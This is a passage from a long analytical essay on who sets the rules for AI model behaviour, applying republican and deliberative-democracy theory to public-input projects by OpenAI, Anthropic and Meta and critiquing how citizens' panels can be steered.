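In other respects, some Chinese citizens had more control over local budgets than the public has over the rules for AI behavior. In Yanjin County, a process introduced in 2013 let randomly selected citizens and elected representatives propose budget changes and decide on them by majority vote. An AI developer's advisers usually have no binding vote.

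He and Warren think consultation will probably strengthen authoritarian rule in the short term but could eventually lead to democracy, because people who have had a say come to expect one, and officials who need the public's cooperation have reason to include everyone affected. They know of no country that has democratized this way. A developer has even less reason to move toward sharing power, because it needs the cooperation of its customers, staff and regulators, but hardly that of a job applicant whom its model turns down.

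### If users can leave

Defenders of the developers can answer that nobody has to use a particular model, and that a subscriber, unlike a slave, is free to leave. Republicans have to take this reply seriously, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that markets need not involve domination and may even reduce it. For example, an employee with ten other job offers has little to fear from one boss.

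The reply largely succeeds for someone who picks a chatbot for personal use. In 2026 that person can choose among capable models from several companies. Some of these models can be downloaded, and a developer can't change a downloaded copy. The developer therefore has little power over a user who dislikes one of its rules.

The reply is much weaker for people who never chose the model. Hamilton gives two reasons why leaving social media isn't enough, and both apply to AI. First, to escape Google's collection of data through email and stored documents, a person would have to give up most of the internet, even at work. As employers, schools and hospitals build AI into their services, it may become just as hard to avoid. Second, people who leave a platform still live with the politicians and laws chosen by those who stay. Similarly, someone who has never used a chatbot can be outvoted by neighbors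 who learned about an issue from one.

Industry concentration makes it even harder for users to leave for another developer, though the evidence is indirect. Maas and Moreno Inglés describe a "small corporate oligarchy" and cite a report finding that deals by companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft made up two-thirds of the $27 billion that young AI companies raised in 2023. That figure shows who funds AI development, not how many models users can choose from, and it is now three years old.

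A better reason for concern is that many products run on the same few models. Bondre, writing for an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, explains that developers build foundation models for broad use and that adapted versions can inherit the original's biases. If a patient switches health apps because of a bad answer, the new app may run on the same model. Showing that users can escape one developer's rules would therefore require counting the underlying models, not just the competing apps.

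### If the law already sets limits

Laws on fraud, discrimination, privacy and product safety limit AI developers' power, and republicans regard good laws as a source of freedom. Pettit expects the state to protect people from domination by commercial bodies as well as by individuals. Hamilton counts the European Union's Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act as partial checks of this kind, because they restrict how technology companies gather data and require them to do more to police content.

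These limits still leave developers a lot of discretion. A law may forbid a model to give negligent medical advice without specifying which treatments it should mention first. Rules about participation leave similar discretion. Maas and Moreno Inglés quote passages from the EU's AI Act that tell companies to involve outside stakeholders "when relevant" or say that they "could" do so. The Act has real force in other areas, but this wording lets the developer decide whether to consult anyone else.

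Pettit's reasoning suggests a stronger version of the reply. If a master who never interferes still controls his slave, then a parliament that could overrule a developer but chooses not to arguably controls the developer too. The developer would be writing its rules with parliament's permission. Citizens who controlled parliament would then control the rules indirectly, as Andrea controls Bob.

This is a good argument wherever the parliament could step in. Hamilton doubts that most parliaments can, because technology companies change their products faster than legislators respond and operate in many countries at once. The second problem gets worse as more of the world relies on a few models, because more of the people affected then live outside the countries that could effectively overrule the developers. A pharmacist in Nairobi may deal every day with advice from a model built in California,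 but has no vote in the United States, and Kenya's parliament has much less leverage over the company than Congress does.

### If a private company needs no mandate

A novelist doesn't need the public's permission to write a book, and a software company doesn't usually need it to design a product. Governments need a democratic mandate because they force people to obey. On this view, the developer never owed the public a say, so the medical company's weekend was a courtesy it could withdraw.

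"Against 'Democratizing AI'" (2022), by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, gives a more detailed argument. According to Maas and Moreno Inglés, he favors a deliberative approach to governing AI but rejects the idea that more participation is always better. Participation takes money and time and may produce worse decisions. It is worth these drawbacks where an institution coerces people, has pervasive effects on their lives or involves them in a system of cooperation. Himmelreich thinks AI by itself does none of these things. It coerces people only in areas that were already coercive, such as courts and public administration. Its pervasive effects come from the social structures around it, and it creates no new system of cooperation.

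Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that AI coerces people in a broader sense, because medicine, finance and the courts have adopted it so thoroughly that nobody can opt out. This stretches the word "coercion", as they partly admit, and by the same reasoning electricity would be coercive too. They also argue that a system's effects can't be separated from the society that uses it, since developers build their values into the design. This point is sound, because if a developer's definition of fairness affects who gets a loan, the bank's older habits aren't the only cause. They don't answer his claim about cooperation in any detail.

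Critics who object to developers' power don't need the broader sense of coercion, because domination doesn't require coercion. A kindly master dominates his slaves even if he never coerces them. Himmelreich's conditions may therefore be the wrong test for the objection from power, even if they are the right test for whether the benefits of mass participation outweigh its drawbacks.

Republicans also have reason to care about the novelist's freedom. Pettit includes speech and trade among the basic liberties, and a public with a veto over every product could dominate the people who make them. *Position* (2025) proposes a collective "right to AI" that would let the public help shape the objectives, data practices and risk thresholds of AI systems. This goes well beyond a person's right to an explanation or to challenge a decision, and it seems excessive for a model with a few thousand willing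 users.

But the objection from power doesn't depend on such a right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, most republicans want citizens to have an effective opportunity to contest decisions, but don't expect every law to express the people's collective will. By that standard, a developer may design its product without a mandate but needs to be answerable for what the product does to people who can't avoid it. A chatbot's friendly tone can stay a private matter. A rule about which job applicants a widely used model recommends is harder to treat as private, and the case for outside control gets stronger as more employers rely on the same few models.

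### If governments would be worse

Letting an elected government set the rules might only replace domination by developers with domination by the state. Roman republicans distinguished domination by the state (*imperium*) from domination by private parties (*dominium*), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Pettit accepts that any state strong enough to protect its citizens is probably strong enough to dominate them. A government that controlled how AI models discuss its record would be especially dangerous, because it could impose its preferences on every developer at once.

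Public bodies can also consult people and ignore them. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, studied 22 documents on three American cases: a tool for screening families in Allegheny County, a police surveillance program in Detroit, and Oakland's rules for community control of surveillance technology. Detroit held a formal, fully documented participation process that changed nothing. Pandey and Saxena blame the way institutions keep records. Officials can easily log attendance and suggestions for improvement, but they have no category for a demand not to use the system at all, so it disappears from the record.

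Oakland did better because residents had a law to rely on, but the law made an exception for urgent circumstances, which its own organizers immediately recognized as a way around it. Pandey and Saxena chose the three cases for their differences and relied on documents, so we can't tell from their study how common such failures are. It does show that neither an elected government nor a legal duty to consult is enough to give the public control.

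This reply refutes the view that public ownership of the rules would automatically make them legitimate. It doesn't excuse the developer, because republicans object to uncontrolled power whoever holds it. The people affected by a developer's rules have no way to remove its management comparable to voting out a government.

The two dangers can also combine. Hamilton describes how Elon Musk, the owner of X, complied with demands from Turkey's leaders to censor some content before an important election. A company that can change its rules alone can change them quickly when a government asks. If most people rely on a few models, the government has to persuade only the few companies that make them.

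## What have AI developers claimed and done?

In 2009 Facebook adopted rules that let users vote on certain changes to its governing documents. The result would bind the company if more than 30% of active users took part. In late 2012 Facebook proposed several changes, including abolishing the voting system. About 669,000 people voted, and roughly 88% of them opposed the changes. But Facebook had over a billion users by then, so a binding result needed some 300 million votes. The company treated the vote as advice and went ahead with the changes.

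Facebook argued that the system, which triggered a vote once a proposal had attracted enough comments, rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality. That may well have been true, and Facebook didn't claim that its users had agreed. Still, turnout would have had to be about 450 times higher for the objectors to win. Facebook had set that threshold, and a company risks very little by giving users the final say if it also sets the conditions for using it.

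None of the AI projects described below gave the public even a conditional veto over the rules of a commercial model. But the companies have said a lot about the public's role, and they have usually reported who took part and who decided.

### OpenAI's promise to share the decision

In February 2023, less than three months after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI responded to complaints that the model's answers were politically biased or offensive. In *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), it accepted many of the complaints and said it planned to improve the model's default behavior, give users more room to customize it, and seek public input on its defaults and outer limits.

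OpenAI went further than promising to listen, writing that many decisions about defaults and limits "should be made collectively". It said that if it tried to make all of them alone, it would fail its charter's commitment to "avoid undue concentration of power". It also wanted to give influence to people affected by AI systems as well as those who use them. This would include a job applicant whose letter a model reads.

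But a collective decision is different from public input, and the post switched from one to the other without explanation. Apart from plans, it reported only two modest steps. OpenAI had asked outsiders to look for flaws in its models and had recently begun to collect views on AI in education.

OpenAI wrote that users should be able to customize their AI "up to limits defined by society", a phrase that sounds like the systemic view. Apart from the law, society has no institution that sets such limits, so OpenAI had to decide what they were for ChatGPT. The company acknowledged that defining the limits was the hard part.

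Three months later, OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) announced ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in setting rules democratically. Each team had to involve at least 500 participants and publish a report by October 20, about 14 weeks after OpenAI planned to choose the winners. The suggested questions included when, if ever, an AI assistant should give medical advice and how it should describe controversial public figures.

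OpenAI's demanding definition of a democratic process required a broadly representative group to exchange opinions, deliberate, and "ultimately decide on an outcome" by a transparent procedure. OpenAI also said that no single person, company or even country should dictate such decisions. But it did not intend the experiments to bind anyone, "at least for now", and it cared more about improving the methods than about the answers. It called the program a complement to government regulation, not a substitute, and asked applicants to guard against participation washing.

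These caveats make it hard to accuse the program of laundering. OpenAI didn't present any rule as the outcome of the experiments, and it told applicants in advance that the results would have no authority. A critic can fairly say the company praised a kind of process it wasn't offering, but anyone who read the announcement could see that.

Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied, and a committee of OpenAI staff and outside experts picked ten. The results, which OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) summarizes, include several warnings for any company that wants to cite public opinion:

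- Many teams found that people's views changed often, sometimes from one day to the next.
- Some found that participants recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more supportive of the models' behavior in general.
- Most had serious difficulty recruiting people with poor access to technology.
- A team in the Philippines found that speech recognition software struggled to transcribe several of the country's main languages.

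The second finding is a problem for developers because recruiting online is the cheapest way to run a survey, and a company that does so will tend to unintentionally overestimate support for its own rules.

One team, Collective Dialogues, had American participants draft guidelines on divisive topics, including vaccine information, and every guideline got more than 72% support from Democrats, independents and Republicans alike. But in each session, a few people thought it was always wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions. Majority voting led to outcomes these people strongly disagreed with, and a company that reported only the 72% figure would leave out their disagreement.

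OpenAI reported no change to its models' rules as a result of the grants. It formed a "Collective Alignment" team to build a system for collecting public input and using it to steer the models.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023, Anthropic trained a model on rules that members of the public had proposed. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, it recruited about 1,000 American adults and asked them to help pick rules for a chatbot. The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and can add their own. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

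Turning the votes into a constitution required many decisions, and the organizers made them:

- They admitted only people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and had read news about it. In pilots without this filter, confused participants submitted off-topic statements.
- They provided 21 example statements to start the discussion, some from Anthropic's own constitution.
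- The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that it judged hateful, irrelevant, duplicated or technically infeasible, among other grounds. This left 275.
- The team merged similar statements and rewrote them in the form its training method needed. Three statements about racism and sexism, for example, became one principle.

The filter probably improved the statements, but it also excluded people with little interest in AI, whom the rules may affect as much as anyone. Anthropic described these judgment calls at length and admitted that reasonable people could disagree with some of them. It wasn't sure it should have removed the duplicates, since keeping them might have represented majority opinion better.

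The organizers affected the content more by keeping only statements with enough support in both of the opinion groups that Polis had identified. They therefore dropped the statement that AI should put the common good before individual rights, along with its near opposite, that AI should put individual liberty before collective welfare. Requiring consensus is a reasonable way to avoid imposing one group's values on the other. But a model still has to respond when a user raises such a conflict, and if the constitution doesn't mention it, the response depends on the rest of the training, which the company controls.

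The finished document overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution by about half, but put more weight on objectivity and accessibility. Anthropic then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. In the few tests Anthropic ran, the models did equally well at language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model with the public constitution showed less bias in all nine social categories tested, especially for disability and physical appearance.

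Anthropic believed its experiment might be one of the first times that members of the public had "collectively directed the behavior of a language model". That description is fair, if generous, for the research model. It would be false of the commercial Claude models, and Anthropic didn't apply it to them. It pointed to its own "outsized role" and said of the commercial constitution that "we wrote the constitution ourselves". In a policy memo on the experiment, Anthropic wrote that a small number of developers set the values of AI models and that the public has little opportunity to weigh in. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), the academic paper on the project, opens by describing a growing consensus that developers "should not be the sole deciders" of how language models behave.

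The claim that this was "deliberation" is weaker. Participants voted on an average of 34 statements each and could add their own. Proposing a rule for others to vote on is a small part of exchanging reasons, but most of the process resembled a survey in which the respondents had written many of the questions. Steiner's complaint about concept stretching applies here, though the experiment would have been just as useful if it had not been called deliberation.

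This research had one documented effect on a product. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in 2024, it added a principle encouraging respect for disability rights to their constitution and credited the research as the source. The public did influence the constitution, since the company's own list had lacked this principle, but the company adopted one suggestion from many and chose which one.

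### Meta's forums and the view from inside the labs

Meta's Community Forums came closer to deliberation in the demanding sense. Meta ran them with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, using the Deliberative Poll, which officials in Zeguo had used to choose infrastructure projects. The first, in 2022, brought together more than 6,000 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying and harassment in virtual reality. Another, in October 2023, asked 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States about the principles that should guide AI chatbots. The participants talked in small online groups, questioned experts, and answered the same survey before and after.

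Meta only consulted its participants and kept the decision about its chatbots for itself. It therefore gave them less power than officials in Zeguo gave their participants, even though those officials worked for an authoritarian state. The discussion Meta held may still have been equally good.

*Going Public* (Groves et al., 2023), a study from the same period, helps explain why companies stopped at consultation. It draws on 12 interviews with industry practitioners and subject-matter experts about public participation in commercial AI labs. The interviewees saw participation as a way to build AI that benefits society. But it was expensive, isolated teams did it without much coordination, some interviewees worried about exploiting participants, and companies had no incentive to be open about it. As a result, the projects were piecemeal, gave participants no decision-making power, and had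 little lasting impact on the labs.

Twelve interviews are too few to show how common these problems were, and the study predates most of the projects described here, so it is best read as history. One of its findings counts against the simplest version of the laundering charge, because companies that mainly wanted participation as cover would have had an incentive to advertise it. That incentive may have grown since the study, given that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all publicized such projects by the end of 2023.

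### OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec

OpenAI released its first major revision of the Model Spec in February 2025. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) attributed the changes to external feedback and the company's own research. OpenAI also mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people and wrote that it wanted to consider much broader public input "in the future", in effect admitting that this version lacked it.

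In August 2025, OpenAI published the results of a public survey in *Collective alignment*, which began with the principle that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behavior for everyone. The company recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking.

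The participants did not review the Model Spec. To compare their views with it, OpenAI had one of its reasoning models rank the same answers according to the Spec, and found that participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

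The 80% figure shows that people's choices mostly matched one model's interpretation of the rules, not that people approved of the rules, let alone of OpenAI's right to set them. If OpenAI counted agreement separately for each of the six pairs that four answers make, random guessing would have produced 50% agreement. The model had also learned from data about human preferences, as OpenAI pointed out, so some of the agreement may have come from that training rather than from the Spec. However, the researchers deliberately chose prompts on which people were likely to differ, which probably made agreement lower than it would be for ordinary requests.

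OpenAI then looked for changes that would reduce the disagreements. In one method, a reasoning model proposed amendments and tested whether they improved agreement with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted proposals, and a model checked them against the participants' written reasons. The researcher worked more slowly but caught things the automated method missed, such as the importance participants would place on indirect signs of suicidal intent.

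OpenAI staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy, product changes already under way, and risks that the survey couldn't reveal. The company adopted some, deferred others, and rejected others on principle or because they weren't feasible. It was less likely to change the rules with the highest authority, which neither users nor the businesses that build on its models can override. The public therefore had the most influence over rules that people could already change for themselves.

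OpenAI had a serious reason for reviewing the proposals. Someone who ranks one political message sees a single answer, and can't see what happens if a campaign generates a million of them. Participants also judged sexual content without having to consider children's safety or emotional dependence, as the company noted. One remedy would have been more deliberation, with participants discussing these risks with one another and then ranking the answers again. OpenAI accepted that future work needed more time for deliberation, but in this case its own staff weighed the risks.

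OpenAI did better than the hypothetical developer that loosened its rule on medical advice. It published the data, described the proposals it rejected as well as those it adopted, and listed its study's weaknesses. It acknowledged that it had never gone back to ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant, and that so much automation might not provide enough legitimacy. Outsiders who suspect that the company ignored the participants can examine the published data and the rejected proposals.

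The two-sentence summary under the title is less careful. It says that people "largely agree with the Spec" and that OpenAI "adopted changes from the disagreements". Both statements are defensible, but the summary leaves out that the participants had not reviewed the Spec and that OpenAI had turned down some of their preferences. Most people who hear about such an exercise probably get only a summary like this one.

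### Who approves the rules in 2026

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains how the company now writes its rules. Anyone at OpenAI can comment or propose a change. Dozens of employees have written parts of the text, and many more from research, product, safety, legal, communications and other departments have given input. Final approval comes from "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders". These appear to be people within OpenAI, since the company calls the process internal.

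In the same account, the public has a real but smaller role. OpenAI wrote that many changes since 2024 were based on public feedback, which it received through feedback forms, published criticism and "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs". Public feedback is one of four usual sources of change, along with problems found internally, new company policies, and new products. The company also values the Spec as something the public can "read, inspect, and debate". That is a sound reason to publish it, since people can't object to rules they haven't seen.

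OpenAI made a much larger claim when it said it was investing in public feedback mechanisms such as collective alignment "to help keep humanity in control" of how AI is used and how its behavior is shaped. A survey of 1,000 people, whose results the company may decline to follow, doesn't give humanity control over anything. Even softened by the word "help", the claim is exaggerated, but in context it doesn't hide who decides, because a reader who continues will find out who approves the text. If a spokesperson quoted the sentence alone to answer "Who chose this rule?", it would be much closer to laundering.

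OpenAI didn't cite public input to justify its most recent update, on August 18, 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists clearer principles on how models should relate to teenagers, guidance on false premises in users' questions, and a new section on being clear about a model's capabilities and limits. It doesn't mention public input on any of these changes, though such input may still have played a part.

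Anthropic, by contrast, tested a constitution drawn from public input in 2023 but turned mainly to experts for the long document it published in January 2026. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe that document, *Claude's Constitution*, as a statement of Anthropic's intentions for the model. They list who wrote which parts and thank 16 outside commenters by name, including a Catholic bishop, legal scholars and AI safety researchers. When announcing it, Anthropic said it had sought feedback from external experts and hoped an outside community would arise to criticize such documents, but it didn't claim that the public had approved the text.

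The constitution also says that if Anthropic, the businesses that deploy Claude and its users disagree about a question of safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes "get the final say". This passage is more about control of the model than about who writes the rules, but Anthropic both writes the rules and enforces them. Elsewhere Askell and colleagues write that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, but that Anthropic takes "full responsibility" for its actions regardless.

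Askell and colleagues appeal once to what other people would accept. Where complete neutrality between moral views is impossible or undesirable, they aim for value judgments that "wide swaths of relevant stakeholders can feel reasonably comfortable with". This resembles Cohen's test of what free and equal people *could* agree to, and has the same weakness for anyone who decides on behalf of others. Anthropic estimates what people would be comfortable with, and the constitution provides no procedure for those people to tell Anthropic that it guessed wrong.

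Calling the document a constitution may suggest more public authority than it has. Askell and colleagues explain that no existing term was perfect, and that they mean what "constitutes" Claude, as when people speak of a person's constitution. But the political meaning is hard to avoid. An analysis in Lawfare compared the document with the US Constitution and discussed which outside actors might help shape the text. It found that the document's meaning for the average person was still unclear.

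Anthropic has since consulted more widely. Its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (May 2026) described meetings with scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, and said these conversations "might inform" the constitution. One conversation, with scholars of character formation about how a mentor can serve as an external conscience, had already led researchers to give Claude a tool that returned a short reminder of its ethical commitments. When the tool was built into the model's decision process, misaligned behavior fell markedly on several internal tests. The researchers don't yet know whether the drop came from the reminder's content or just from the pause it created.

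Anthropic describes how the idea led to the experiment, which is good evidence that a conversation with outsiders changed what the company did. But the people it consulted were experts it chose, so the example shows that some outsiders had influence, not that a broad range of people were included.

A study of nearly 81,000 Claude users, published in March 2026, had the opposite strengths. Anthropic asked them what they wanted from AI, and its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) says they were in 159 countries. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page says that the team that does such research uses its findings to change Claude's behavior. But a sample of 81,000 users is no more representative of non-users than a sample of 800, and a person who hopes that AI will free up time for cooking with their mother hasn't expressed a view on any behavior rule. Anthropic can use the study to learn which benefits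 to aim for. The study would be weak evidence that the public backs the constitution, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have used it that way.

### When executives cite the public mood

AI developers describe their public-input projects more carefully than their rule changes. Researchers write up the projects and explain their methods, while executives announcing rule changes have less space and more reason to persuade.

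In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its third-party fact-checking program in the United States and loosen its rules about what people may post. He called the recent elections a "cultural tipping point" toward prioritizing speech, and described Meta's restrictions on subjects such as immigration and gender as "out of touch with mainstream discourse". These rules govern people's posts rather than an AI model's behavior, but Zuckerberg's reasoning is close to what critics fear, because he read a conclusion into a debate across society and gave it as a reason for a company rule.

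Zuckerberg offered no measure of where mainstream discourse stood, and an opponent could have cited plenty of mainstream discourse on the other side. He also gave reasons unrelated to public mood, such as the number of harmless posts that Meta's filters removed by mistake, and he spoke throughout of what Meta was going to do. Some critics suspected that the real reason was pressure from the incoming president. Donald Trump, asked whether Meta was responding to his threats, said "Probably", but he was guessing and had an interest in appearing powerful, so his answer doesn't establish Meta's motive. If the critics were right, the talk of a cultural tipping point would have obscured the reason for the decision, but it would still have been clear that Meta made it.

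OpenAI's decision on adult content is closer to the subject, since it concerns what a model may write. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. He said the company had made ChatGPT restrictive out of concern for users' mental health, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems. He cited the principle of treating adults like adults. After criticism, he added that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the new boundary to the way society treats R-rated films.

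Altman cited users' wishes and an existing social convention. He based the decision on the company's own principle, though he could also have cited the survey from two months before, in which sexual content was one of the main areas where respondents disagreed with the Spec. In his remark about moral police, he used the lack of a public mandate as an argument for permitting more. The argument has some force, because an unelected company should hesitate before telling adults what they may read. But allowing erotica also affects other people, such as a teenager who gets past the age check, and OpenAI has no public mandate to make that choice either.

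### How often do developers make the laundering argument?

The full argument is that a developer's rule has the authority of the public debate that came before it. The table compares this argument with seven announcements from 2025 and 2026 that introduced, changed or explained rules.

| Announcement | Role it gave the public | Who it presented as deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's moderation rules, January 2025 | A change in public mood was one reason | Meta |
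| OpenAI's Model Spec, February 2025 | External feedback was one basis for the changes | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's collective alignment, August 2025 | A survey led to some of the changes | OpenAI, after internal review |
| OpenAI's adult-content decision, October 2025 | Users' wishes and social convention were reasons | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's constitution, January 2026 | None, though outside experts commented | Anthropic, with named authors |
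| OpenAI's account of the Model Spec, March 2026 | Public feedback led to many changes | OpenAI staff from several departments |
| OpenAI's Model Spec update, August 2026 | None | OpenAI |

None of the seven makes the full argument. Five make a weaker claim, that public opinion or feedback influenced the rule or counted in its favor. All seven present the rule as the company's own decision, but only the announcements of August 2025 and March 2026 explain how outside proposals move through the company. The 2023 projects fit the same pattern, since OpenAI and Anthropic both described them as experiments and said that developers had too much power to set the rules.

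Seven prominent announcements from three companies are a small, non-random sample. All are written statements or prepared remarks, which lawyers and communications staff have usually checked, and a company might argue more loosely in a private meeting with regulators. But if laundering through public debate were already a standard defense, it would be strange for none of these announcements to use it.

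The weaker claim deserves more attention because it is common and usually hard to test. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that many changes to the Spec were based on public feedback, but it did not say there which changes, or how often it had declined to act on feedback. The August 2025 survey is the main exception. It covered about 1,000 people and one round of revisions, and OpenAI has since updated the Spec without reporting a comparable exercise for each new version.

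## Would relying on a single deliberative forum be safer?

A critic who distrusts appeals to society-wide debate might ask developers to rely on one well-run citizens' panel instead. A panel has a list of members, a timetable and a written result. If a company announced that 150 citizens had approved a rule they had rejected, any of them could tell a reporter. Nobody could correct a false account of "the public conversation" with the same authority.

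This advantage only guards against false reports of what the panel concluded. Defenders of the systemic view reply that even an honest panel can't be relied on so heavily, and that a company can steer a panel's conclusions without misreporting anything.

### Why one forum isn't enough

The Manifesto's premise is that no single forum, even an "ideally constituted" one, could legitimate most of a democracy's decisions. Better recruitment or fairer briefing papers would therefore not remove this limit.

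One difficulty is that a single forum leaves out most people. In a country of 60 million, an assembly of 150 has one member for every 400,000 people, and almost everyone else never hears the reasons its members exchanged. James Fishkin, who developed the Deliberative Poll, thinks the results should still carry weight. As Dryzek quotes him, a panel's considered judgments are "the ones the public would support under good conditions". But this has the same weakness as Cohen's test, because it is a claim about what people would accept.

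Citizens' forums also tend to justify positions less fully than legislatures do, as the Swiss comparison suggested. Dryzek reports that researchers found the same gap in a European Deliberative Poll. They suspected it would shrink in a long-lived panel whose members became experts, such as the British Columbia assembly on electoral reform, which met for several months. Nobody had evidence on this when Dryzek wrote in 2017.

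A developer also has far more rules than a panel could consider. If its document contained 100 disputed rules and a panel could deal with two in a weekend, the panel would need 50 weekends, and the developer would probably have revised the document before the panel finished.

All this counts against a developer that relies on a panel alone, but it doesn't help one that cites a panel, a survey and the newspapers together, because several forums may not be enough either. Dryzek points out that a system could be indefensible even if every part deliberated well. A company that ran excellent panels and ignored them all would be an example.

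### How a company can hide behind a good panel

Suppose a developer recruits a panel of 150 people by lot, pays them properly, hires neutral facilitators and publishes the transcripts. It asks the panel how its model should word advice about medicine doses. The panel recommends plain language and a reminder to check with a pharmacist, and the developer adopts both. The developer then announces that a citizens' panel shaped its policy on medical advice.

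The announcement is true, but the company never asked the panel whether the model should recommend doses at all, or how much testing it needed first. In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2025) finds that OpenAI's 2023 call for democratic experiments was similarly selective. OpenAI raised questions that AI companies find a nuisance, such as how to present disputed views, but avoided the questions of who decides on the release of new models and who gets the money. Farrell has met many people working on these projects who sincerely believe in them, but he thinks panels also offer more cynical companies some democratic legitimacy "without any troubling expansion of political accountability".

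The company also controls the timing. *Deliberative ecologies* (Mendonça, Veloso and colleagues, 2024) describes disputes in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, where mining companies could hurry a controversial project through before opponents organized, or let it stall until public attention had faded. A developer could likewise convene its panel a month before a launch, when its staff can still change the wording but not the product.

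Afterwards, the company decides what to do with the answer. Farrell explains the problem using the work of political theorist Hanna Pitkin, who examined the idea that an assembly represents a nation as a map represents a country. A map provides information but doesn't act on anyone's behalf. Likewise, people who resemble the public in age, income and opinion can show a company what the public might think, but the public never authorized them and can't hold them to account. Farrell adds that the group has probably broken up before most people learn what it decided.

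A company can find it easier to defend a unilateral decision by citing a panel than by citing scattered public debate. Journalists and campaigners are still at work after a company cites them and can object to how it used their words, while a panel's members go back to their jobs and leave a report that looks like a verdict. A panel's findings are harder to misreport than public debate, but the panel is easier to steer because one organization sets it up.

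### Checking what surrounds the panel

An analyst who takes the systemic view would look beyond the panel's meetings, to who chose the question beforehand and who could act on the answer afterwards. Dryzek's seven components can serve as a checklist. For the company that asked about wording, the results would be:

| Component | What the analyst finds |
|---|---|
| Private sphere | Present: patients and their families discuss the model's advice |
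| Public space | Present: doctors, journalists and campaigners argue about it |
| Empowered space | Present, but inside the company, whose staff approve the rule |
| Transmission | Weak: the main channel is a panel that the company can open or close |
| Accountability | Missing: nobody outside can make the staff defend the rule, or replace them |
| Meta-deliberation | Missing: only the company reviews whether it asked the right question |
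| Decisiveness | Missing for the public: the company can overturn whatever the panel concludes |

The developer can truthfully say that people are talking and that it is listening to some of them, but it lacks most of what would connect the talk to the decision. Critics can therefore use the theory that seemed to excuse the developer to make specific complaints against it.

According to the Manifesto, as Mendonça and colleagues summarize it, a deliberative system can go wrong because its parts lose contact with one another, because they are too tightly bound to correct one another, because partisans stop listening, or because one actor dominates the rest. A developer that convenes the panel, writes the question and judges the answer fits the last description well.

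The checklist can't show how good or bad the system is overall. Dryzek complains that Mansbridge and her co-authors tell analysts to judge the whole system but don't show them how. Adding up the opportunities to take part won't work, because including some people, such as internet trolls, can drive others out. He proposes asking whether people can examine the norms that hold their political community together, critically and as equals.

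He illustrates this with the campaigns to deny that smoking causes cancer and that burning fossil fuels changes the climate. According to the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, the organizers mainly wanted to create a debate about science that was largely settled. Measured by the number of arguments, public discussion was growing. Dryzek thinks the campaigns damaged the norms of balance and fairness, which had led serious journalists to give the deniers equal time. Mansbridge and her co-authors had hoped that rival partisan media would expose one another's falsehoods, but defeating the deniers on smoking took decades. A developer that cites a lively debate should therefore expect questions about who started and funded it.

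A company could also claim to meet the missing items on the checklist by calling an internal complaints team "accountability" and an annual staff review "meta-deliberation". Dryzek's definition rules out the first, because it requires decision-makers to answer to public space. An analyst who forgets that requirement could conclude that a company meets every item on the checklist even though it answers to no one outside the company.

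By comparison, Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, established in 2009, is much harder to steer. A citizens' jury studies a measure on which the state is about to hold a referendum, such as the legalization of medical marijuana. The jury writes up the main arguments on both sides, and the state sends them to every voter in the official pamphlet. Researchers found that jurors who ended up on opposite sides helped one another make their points clearly. The voters then decide, and the result binds the state government.

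Citizens propose the measure, the date of the vote limits the timing, and the voters decide what to do with the jury's work, so the government doesn't control the three things that the developer controlled. Dryzek also prefers this order of events, in which campaigners make their case, the jury reflects on it, and then the public decides. When a panel only advises officials or a company, the reflection comes first, and nobody has to reflect on the arguments that insiders make later.

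### Whom are citizens supposed to trust?

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to several popular ways of improving democracy because they ask citizens to defer blindly to others. *Juridicocratic Shortcuts to the Long Participatory Road of Democracy?*, a discussion of her book *Democracy without Shortcuts*, lists three, which ask citizens to defer to majorities, experts or people chosen by lot. Experts may know more, but a policy still has to be justified to the people who must comply with it. When a panel makes the decision, it bypasses the wider public, whose opinions stay the same.

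Her objection applies most directly to panels with the power to decide, but she also had doubts about panels that only shape policy. *Lafont: Democracy without shortcuts* (2020), a post on the blog Equality by Lot, quotes her earlier conclusion that their general use "would diminish rather than increase the legitimacy of the deliberative system as a whole". She judges panels by their effect on the system, so she isn't rejecting systemic thinking. Some versions of the systemic view are still vulnerable to her objection. In Goodin's sequence, citizens are expected to leave the deliberating to politicians, and a developer whose own staff do all the deliberating asks the public to trust experts.

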